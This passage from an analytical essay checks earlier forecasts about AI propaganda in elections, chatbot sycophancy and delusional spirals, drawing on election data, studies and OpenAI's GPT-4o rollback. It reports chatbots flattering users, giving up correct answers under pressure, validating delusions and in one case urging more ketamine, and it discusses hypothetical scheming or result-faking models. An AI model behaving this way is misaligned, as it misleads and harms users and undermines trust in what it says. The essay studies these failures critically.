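About half the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, and those elections tested the claims of both sides. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of political AI use in *WIRED* magazine's database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some candidates had used AI to translate a speech, for example, and one who had lost his voice used a clone of it. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, outnumbered AI fakes seven to one in the American election.

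Such databases contain only cases that somebody noticed. A fake video of a president is easy to spot once it spreads, but the fake comments and AI-tested headlines that Kokotajlo described are not. The study is therefore good evidence against a wave of deceptive deepfakes but weak evidence about the rest of his forecast.

AI fakes may also have had effects short of changing votes. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quotes a researcher who thought deepfakes had helped stir up hostility between the parties. But it also reports that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

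Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects had not happened. They were partly assessing their own earlier views, since they had been two of the three sceptics in 2023, but their case rests on experiments that other researchers ran. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. Commercial advertising also has weak effects, with a 1% increase in spending typically raising sales by about 0.1%.

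Kokotajlo's scenario of doubled effects looks less alarming beside these figures, because doubling the effect of an advertisement that moves almost nobody still leaves a tiny effect. Chatbots were much more persuasive in the experiments described earlier, but researchers paid people to talk to them. A campaign has to find voters who are willing to chat, and Simon and Altay cite research that found ordinary campaign methods much easier to scale up.

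### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, American campaigns were using AI heavily.

| Reported in 2026 | Spending on AI-made ads | Number of ads |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $80 million | Almost 170 |
| 16 October | At least $137 million | 220 |
| 12 November | $187 million | Not given |

The first row comes from Ridout and Franz (2026), *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. The second comes from Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, which reports a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a group that tracks political advertising. The last comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The final total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The ratio is so large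 mainly because campaigns spent little on such ads in 2024, only about $60,000 by this calculation.

In many of the ads, Republican advertisers used AI to show their opponents alongside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Ridout and Franz blame a "patchwork of state legislation". Kokotajlo had predicted something very close to this for 2026, and also used the word "patchwork".

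These figures measure how much campaigns used AI, not whether the ads changed any votes or worked better than ads made without it. The spending does support one part of the sceptics' argument, that reaching people still costs more than making the ads. The October count works out at about $620,000 per ad, and most of that presumably paid for showing the ads, since AI makes them cheap to produce.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. Influencers, political consultants and other creators mostly used AI openly or to promote their own side, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. Those risks can be large. A magician made the January 2024 fake phone message in President Biden's voice for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, according to PolitiFact.

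If weak demand and costly delivery limit propaganda, cheaper AI won't change much. But if campaigns are holding back because they fear punishment, they could stop once they learn that nobody enforces the rules. The missing disclosures in 2026 fit the second explanation slightly better, although an unlabeled ad doesn't necessarily deceive anyone.

### States and platforms

Influence operations, in which a state or its contractors secretly try to shape opinion, are harder to assess. AI companies and governments publish reports on the operations they catch. These reports prove that operators use AI, but they can't show how many operations go undetected, and counting fake accounts doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

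Even before language models, cost was probably not the main obstacle to governments' online propaganda. Barnes cited a figure of $1.25 million a month for Russia's online campaign around the 2016 American election, which she thought very small. She also cited an estimate that paid party workers wrote about 0.5% of Chinese social media posts. If a government could afford far more human writers but didn't hire them, cheaper automated writing may not give it much more influence. Automation could still help in languages and countries where skilled writers are scarce.

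Kokotajlo reviewed his own forecast with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. On propaganda, he said, "I basically missed this." The writer Scott Alexander, who worked with him on a later forecast, had reached the same verdict a year earlier in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten.

The predicted split into territories failed most clearly. Right-wing and left-wing social networks do exist, but they formed without much push from AI, and many left-wing users stayed on X after Elon Musk bought it. Kokotajlo admitted early on, in reply to a critic under the original story, that predicting a complete right-wing internet by 2024 or so was probably too bold. He now thinks he extrapolated from 2021, when many technology companies openly leaned left and moderated content accordingly. That later became unfashionable, and some companies switched sides.

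Kokotajlo remains unsure about the effect on opinion, and told Collier it could be negligible or as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. This part of the forecast is hard to disprove because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, and a company that wanted to bias its chatbot's answers would do it too subtly for outsiders to see in any single one. Collier doubts that such subtle bias is practical, since models from different companies give similar answers on many political questions and developers have struggled to change that. Kokotajlo doesn't believe the companies are doing it, and points out that no whistleblower has said so.

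### Scoring the warning

| | The 2020 essay | The 2021 story |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partly held up: training on measured persuasion works in experiments, but no one has shown that it strengthens an ideology | Open: there is no public evidence that platforms or campaigns train models on changes in opinion |
| Form | Open: a shift towards fewer or more tenacious ideologies would take years to show | Partly held up: AI-made political content and patchy rules arrived, but the four territories did not |
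| Scale | Open: a modest decline in public reasoning fits the evidence, and so does no decline | Failed for the amount of propaganda in 2024; open for its effect |
| Timing | No date given | Failed: heavy use in American campaign advertising came about two years late |

The doubling of effects by 2026 also stays open, because it would take comparable measurements from 2020 and 2025 to check it.

Kokotajlo was right that a model can learn to persuade from measured changes in opinion, as the reward-model experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues showed. He probably overestimated how much companies would want to use the method for politics, and how easily they could. A company would have to find out what a user believed before and after a conversation, and quickly enough to train on the answer, but it can see almost at once whether the user comes back. Kokotajlo told Collier that someone at OpenAI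 had described its product teams as basically training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them upgrades. This second-hand account describes the same kind of feedback loop, with a commercial goal instead of a political one.

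## Telling users what they want to hear

A chatbot can mislead people even when its owner has no message to spread. If people rate agreeable answers above accurate ones, training on their ratings will push the chatbot towards agreement. Several alignment researchers described this risk before ChatGPT. There is now good evidence of the behaviour and some evidence about its causes.

### Where the warning came from

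In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but can't find ways to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. He credits Wei Dai with this contrast between persuading people and helping them find out what is true, and adds a similar one between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. Because machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, he expected it to favour whatever is easy to measure.

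Cotra introduced the name "Sycophant" in 2021 with an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. Saints care about the child's long-term interests, Schemers want the company for themselves, and Sycophants do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The child can't tell a good business plan from one that only sounds good, and could easily hire a Sycophant. Engineers who train a model on human ratings are in a similar position once the model knows more than the raters.

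Her examples of Sycophant models involve faked results. A financial adviser puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. A biotechnology model secretly releases pathogens so it can quickly produce the cures. A journalism model invents exciting stories to attract readers. None of the examples involves flattery, such as praising a user's bad poem or telling him he was right in a quarrel.

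Barnes came closer to that in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which warns that companies may train AI on "naive customer feedback signals" even if nobody wants to build a persuasive system. She expected this to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, reinforce their beliefs and lock in their misconceptions. Among other things, she recommended against fine-tuning models on such feedback.

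The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong also wrote about "yes-men" in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, but he meant humans, not AIs. He feared that an AI told to satisfy human preferences might turn a person into someone who agrees to anything it suggests. His warning was about AI changing what people want, so it doesn't count here as a forecast of flattering chatbots.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

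A small bias among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot. Suppose a user describes a shaky business plan, and the chatbot can either call it good or point out the problem. Before training on ratings, the chatbot calls the plan good 20% of the time. Raters prefer that answer 60% of the time.

To match those choices, the reward model has to score the agreeing answer higher by some amount, *d*. Under the formula given earlier (the Bradley-Terry model), the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer are e^d. Here the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so *d* = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

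The penalty for drifting from the original chatbot is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. If *p₀* is the old probability of agreeing and *p* the new one, training looks for the *p* that maximises

*p*·*d* − β[*p* ln(*p*/*p₀*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p₀*))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *p₀*/(1 − *p₀*) × e^(*d*/β)

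Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(*d*/β). If β is 0.1, this factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. The chatbot's odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to about 14.4, so it now agrees 94% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the raters and the penalty.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Penalty β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | A 20% habit becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
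| 40% | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1 | 20% |
| 53% | 0.1 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 56% | 0.1 | 11 | 74% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 58 | 94% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |

Training makes the chatbot give the higher-scoring answer as often as the penalty allows, rather than in proportion to the raters' choices. The chatbot therefore ends up agreeing much more often than the raters preferred agreement. For the same reason, a slight preference for frankness among the raters would almost remove the habit of agreeing.

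In real training, engineers usually stop before reaching this optimum, chatbots have more than two possible answers, and companies combine several rewards. But the calculation shows why even a slight preference among raters for agreement or for frankness matters so much.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in real training data. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's views was consistently among the features with the strongest effect. A 6-point advantage corresponds to the 56% row in the table, so it could matter a good deal after training.

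Raters also rewarded truthful answers, but when a user is wrong, a truthful answer has to disagree with them. To test which mattered more, the researchers wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

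Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the people who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. A sycophantic answer can therefore win by fooling the rater, without flattering anyone. Cotra's eight-year-old has the same problem, and hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All of them gave warmer feedback on a poem or argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and Meta's LLaMA 2 had the largest drop.

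### Does training on ratings cause it?

The earliest measurements didn't fit the warning very well. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models answer questions from users who had first described their own views on politics, philosophy or AI research. Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that large models already agreed with the user after pretraining alone, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. The AI research questions were later rerun on OpenAI's models, which showed little or no sycophancy before the later stages of training.

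Yao and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the model's confidence. Suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 2 points, and a user's claim reduces that lead by 1.5. The model keeps its answer, but if the lead had been 1 point, the same claim would have changed it. So a model that rarely changes its answer may still give users' claims plenty of weight.

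One study measured confidence and influence separately in 13 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, and found two behaviours with different origins. After pretraining, every model already deferred to claims in the question. These models also gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, which is often sensible. Abandoning an answer because the user objected was largely absent after pretraining but appeared in every version with further training. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

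This only partly supports the warning. Part of the further training was imitating example conversations, and versions that had done only this part were already more likely to give in. Ratings can't have directly caused that, although some of the example conversations may have come from chatbots trained on ratings. The tests also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they show little about praise or personal advice.

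Evidence from Claude 2's training is mixed too. Sharma and colleagues found that the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed, but other forms of sycophancy did not increase. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began. But the habit persisted through training, which suggests that the reward did not strongly favour frankness.

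### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version praised almost any idea a user had. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users reported that it supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

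The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone, including fresher data, new ways of using memory, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was common.

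The earlier calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates the effect of such a change. If the existing rewards score a frank answer 0.3 points above an agreeing one and β is 0.1, a chatbot that started out agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing about 1% of the time. Adding a thumbs-up reward that scores agreement 0.41 points higher puts the agreeing answer ahead by about 0.1 and raises the rate to just over 40%. A chatbot's behaviour can therefore change a great deal when one reward narrowly overtakes another.

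OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Those that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
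| A specific test for sycophancy | The release process didn't have one |

OpenAI went with the good results from its user trial over its testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was poor protection because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

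OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" but later welcomed the much fuller account of 2 May, comparing it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if user trials went well. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Christiano had expected repairs of this sort. In his story, people control such problems for a while by noticing them and improving the measurements, until the systems become too complicated. Long-term satisfaction is probably harder to raise with compliments, but a model could still raise it without helping the user.

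The episode is good evidence that training on user feedback can contribute to sycophancy, because OpenAI could see its own training data and had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation. But that explanation was an early assessment of several changes made at once. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the thumbs-up reward removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reward contributed.

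### What sycophantic advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conduct, where there is often no fact to check. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is to blame in a dispute. The forum had blamed the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

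The Decoder quotes an example in which someone asked whether it was wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and criticised the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

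| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, compared with critical replies | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make changes | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Sycophancy that people mistake for impartiality fits the definition of manipulation better than open flattery does, because they can't correct for a bias they haven't noticed.

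These experiments compared supportive chatbots with critical ones and had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical chatbots making people more apologetic, rather than supportive ones making them less so. The results show that a chatbot's attitude matters, but not whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

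The ordinary chatbot was biased toward the user's initial leaning, which 62% of its arguments supported. But it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, reducing the gap between their average choices by roughly a fifth. Without AI, that gap was about one standard deviation. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart.

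Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information mattered more than its bias. Even a sycophantic answer usually contains facts and objections that the user hadn't considered, and people who expect flattery can discount it. The extra-sycophantic chatbot, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, produced no detectable convergence, so the bias did have a downside. But it didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot did.

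These results can be reconciled. Someone choosing an investment may want to know the answer, while someone describing a fight with a partner may want to hear that the partner was wrong, and also gives the chatbot only one side of the story. Sycophancy probably does the most harm where users have a stake in being right and nothing will soon prove them wrong.

The studies also suggest that people want only so much flattery. Cheng's participants preferred support to criticism, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to use it again. If approval rises with flattery only up to a point, training on approval should stop increasing flattery near that point. The simple calculation leaves this out because it gives the agreeing answer the same advantage however often the chatbot agrees.

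### Current models

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This tendency has shown no significant trend since 2024. Competition doesn't seem to be making models steadily more sycophantic, but the problem remains after two years of attention.

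A company's models can still get worse between releases. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The change was small on average but concentrated in certain topics and versions.

Tests define sycophancy differently, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers don't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann did compare their automated scores with human ratings and found a strong correlation. But correcting a user's arithmetic is a different skill from telling someone they owe their sister an apology, so a model that passes one test may fail another.

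### Did anyone see it coming?

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that "basically nobody" had predicted this failure, on the forum or elsewhere. The commenter compared it to the way dictators lose touch with reality because nobody dares to contradict them, and imagined everyone having that experience through a device in their pocket. Another user replied that Isaac Asimov had thought of it.

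Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941) is about Herbie, a robot that can read minds and must never harm a human. Herbie treats hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. It assures the psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she loves feels the same way, and tells a mathematician that he is about to become director. Neither is true, and the lies hurt the people they were meant to protect. Herbie lies because of a rule about harm, not ratings, so Asimov didn't predict the cause. But his robot behaves much more like a sycophantic chatbot than Cotra's fraudulent financial adviser does.

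Some people did predict this problem. Barnes named both the training signal and the behaviour, and OpenAI introduced its thumbs-up reward less than four years after she advised against fine-tuning on such feedback. Cotra's essay also clearly influenced later work. Sharma and colleagues cite it as a source of the hypothesis they tested, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy using her phrase about models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update.

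The commenter has a point about emphasis. Barnes gave the idea only a sentence or two in the summary of an essay mostly about ideologies, and she thought the whole persuasion problem was perhaps a tenth as important as standard alignment failures. Cotra was thinking about models powerful enough to run much of civilisation. Neither explored how an AI that approved of every grievance and business idea would affect an ordinary person.

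The LessWrong argument was partly about whether AI systems misbehave because they imitate stories about dangerous AI. The commenter thought sycophancy was a counterexample, because there were hardly any stories about sycophantic AI to imitate. "Liar!" weakens that argument only slightly. A bigger problem is that a model can learn deference without stories about AI, since ordinary writing contains plenty of people agreeing with each other. The results from Yao and colleagues suggest that some sycophancy does come from pretraining.

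### Scoring the warning

| | Cotra: training on approval | Barnes: training on customer feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partly held up: raters reward agreement, but some sycophancy appears before models learn from ratings | Partly held up: OpenAI thinks user feedback contributed to the GPT-4o failure, along with other changes |
| Form | Partly held up: models seek approval at the expense of accuracy, but her examples were faked results | Held up for telling people what they want to hear; open for locking in their beliefs |
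| Scale | Open: her concern was the loss of human control over civilisation | No number given |
| Timing | No date given, but the behaviour appeared in much weaker models than she had in mind | No date given for this part |

Barnes's forecast of locked-in beliefs remains unresolved because the experiments were too short to show what happens after months of agreement. A single chat made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel, while ordinary chatbots moved people away from their initial leanings on economic decisions. Yao and colleagues cite tests of up to 25 turns in which repeated objections made models abandon more of their answers. A user who keeps insisting on a false belief may therefore get more agreement as the conversation goes on.

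## Delusions built up in conversation

A chatbot that agrees too easily may do more harm over several weeks than in any single answer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 such cases.

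### What counts as a delusional spiral

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn. For example, a man might become more and more convinced that he has found a formula that predicts prime numbers. The term describes how the belief grew, not the state the person ends up in.

- If he drops the formula when a mathematician shows him a counterexample, he made an ordinary error.
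- If he goes on believing in it whatever anyone shows him, he may have a delusion, which psychiatrists define as a fixed belief that conflicting evidence doesn't change.
- If he also hears voices, can't speak or think in an orderly way and stops coping with daily life, he probably has psychosis.
- If he has hardly slept for a week and is still bursting with energy, he may be in a manic episode, which can bring delusions of its own.

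The press calls nearly all of these cases "AI psychosis". In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

The line between a delusion and an odd belief is partly a convention. Psychiatrists don't usually call a belief delusional if many people in the patient's culture share it. In *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares chatbots with social media. When social media leads a thousand people to the same strange belief, psychiatrists treat it as a conspiracy theory, but if chatbots lead each of them to a different strange belief, each could get a diagnosis. Alexander isn't sure whether this difference is real or only reflects how psychiatrists classify beliefs.

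Believing that a chatbot is conscious is not in itself a delusion. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, decided in 2022 that the company's language model was sentient. Most experts thought he was wrong, but plenty of mentally healthy people are confused about consciousness.

### Four warnings

Wei Dai gave the oldest of the warnings. His list of unusual ways AI could end in disaster included "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". In memetic warfare of this kind, each side uses AI to spread the beliefs that suit it. Kokotajlo quoted the line at the top of *Persuasion Tools* in November 2020, but said he didn't expect it to happen.

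In an exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai also described how people could come under the influence of AI advisers that are extremely convincing but reason badly. Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so people with equally good AI should be able to defend themselves. This defence assumes that there is an attacker and that a separate system checks their messages. In a delusional spiral there is no attacker, and the user often asks the same chatbot whether the idea makes sense.

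The next warning was a personal account posted to LessWrong on 12 January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT. A software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years described being "hacked" by a chatbot. The engineer had thought of language models as "stupid autocompletes", but after several days of talking to a character called Charlotte, the engineer saw her as a person, felt bad about keeping her confined, and planned to rebuild her on a better system. The illusion ended when the engineer restarted the conversation and Charlotte talked happily about manipulating humans.

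By the definitions above, this was an error, not a delusion, because new evidence corrected it. The warning that came closest to what happened was from a commenter under the account, who thought more broadly that AI wouldn't need to be much more intelligent to get a lot of people addicted or convinced of weird things, even if it had no goal of its own.

The engineer escaped partly because the new conversation started from nothing. ChatGPT later gained a memory that carries details from one conversation to the next, so the same fantasy may continue when a user opens a new chat.

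In September 2024 Yudkowsky asked his followers on X why so many "LLM whisperers", people who spend long hours exploring how language models behave, seemed to be insane. On 27 October he suggested an answer. A user starts with a wild theory about a chatbot, for example that it has absorbed something of Rasputin. Chatbots tend to show people what they want to see, so it responds as if the theory were true, which encourages the user to look more closely. He speculated that this might drive some people into clinical psychosis.

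A month later David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, told people to "seriously consider ceasing all interaction with LLMs released after September 2024". He was responding to a discussion of how strongly a new version of Claude could hook people emotionally, and he compared his advice to telling people in February 2020 to stop holding meetings. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested a milder precaution: using language models only with other people present or reading along.

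The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard raised the risk before either Yudkowsky or davidad, asking in August 2023 whether chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis.

### How agreement can turn into certainty

Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 1% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. Each time the chatbot agrees, the user treats the agreement as evidence and doubles the odds.

| Agreements | Odds that the idea is right | User's belief |
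|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

If a user starts out 1% confident in an idea and doubles the odds each time a chatbot agrees, ten agreements take the user from near-certain doubt to strong belief. But Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, justifies doubling the odds only if the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when the idea is right as when it is wrong. A chatbot that always agrees is just as likely to agree with a wrong idea as a right one, so its agreement is no evidence and the user's confidence should stay at 1%.

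If the chatbot instead agrees with every right idea and 90% of wrong ones, ten agreements should raise the user's confidence in an idea to just under 3% (the odds grow by a factor of 1/0.9^10, or about 2.9). Even that is too high if the user keeps asking about the same idea, because the chatbot's answers are not independent of each other.

In this example, the user spirals by giving agreement too much weight. Chandra and colleagues asked whether a person who always applied Bayes' rule correctly could spiral too.

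### Why a perfect reasoner can spiral

In their model, a user is unsure whether a claim is true, such as the claim that vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
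3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it flatters, which means it gives whatever report best supports the opinion she just stated, and makes one up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report changes her odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at 50%, she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it (1.5^12 is about 130). An impartial chatbot will hardly ever produce such a surplus, because most of the facts are evidence against the falsehood.

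Flattery changes this by making the reports depend on what she already believes. If *b* is her belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next report supports the falsehood is

π*b* + 0.4(1 − π)

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a flattering chatbot that can only report true facts. When the user states a false opinion, the chatbot can support it if at least one of its two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she states the true opinion, it has to report a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). The table gives the chance that the next report misleads her when the flattering chatbots have π = 0.8.

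| Her belief in the falsehood | Impartial chatbot | Flatterer that can invent facts | Flatterer limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 40% |
| 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |

With the inventing chatbot, once her belief passes about 53%, each reply is more likely to move her further from the truth than back towards it. With the truthful flatterer, this tipping point is about 76%. There is no tipping point with the impartial chatbot, because its reports don't depend on her opinion.

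The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery, and counted a spiral as catastrophic if the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with the impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when the chatbot flattered the user only 10% of the time, and they happened in half of all conversations when it always flattered her. A user who is always flattered learns nothing about the world and becomes certain of whichever opinion she voiced first.

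A chatbot that made up random facts, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often than the flattering chatbot at every level. So in the model, flattery does damage beyond that done by false statements. The flattering chatbot only supports the user's latest opinion, without aiming to convince her of anything in particular, and her false certainty builds up from there.

### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

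Two obvious remedies are to stop chatbots from making things up and to tell users that chatbots flatter. Both helped in the simulations, but neither solved the problem.

| Remedy | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| The chatbot reports only true facts | Fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot, even at 10% flattery |
| The user knows the chatbot may flatter, and estimates how often | Far fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot at 10% to 50% flattery |
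| Both together | Spirals stay rare, but are more common than with an impartial chatbot from 20% flattery upwards |

A user who has been warned about flattery does better against a chatbot that flatters heavily than one that flatters moderately, because constant agreement is easy to notice. She does worse against a chatbot that flatters her with selected true facts than one that invents facts, because the selected facts look much like an honest sample, while invented ones reveal the flattery sooner.

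Suspicion doesn't always help real users either. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions kept getting worse.

In the basic model, the word "ideal" in the paper's title applies only to the user's arithmetic, because she is badly wrong about the chatbot, which she takes to be impartial. The forewarned user is closer to an ideal reasoner, and probability theory limits how often she can go wrong. If she starts out 50% sure of the falsehood and has the right expectations about the chatbots she might meet, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it is at most 1 in 99, averaged over those chatbots. Even a small rate of spiraling affects many people, though, when a billion use chatbots.

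A more serious limitation is that the simulated users start undecided. A user who gives a strange idea a 1% chance would voice it only once in a hundred rounds, so a flattering chatbot would nearly always confirm the truth and reinforce the user's scepticism. Real people probably behave differently, since somebody with an exciting idea tends to talk about it, however unlikely it seems. The model better explains how someone undecided becomes certain of something false than how an outlandish idea gets started.

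### What people and chatbots wrote

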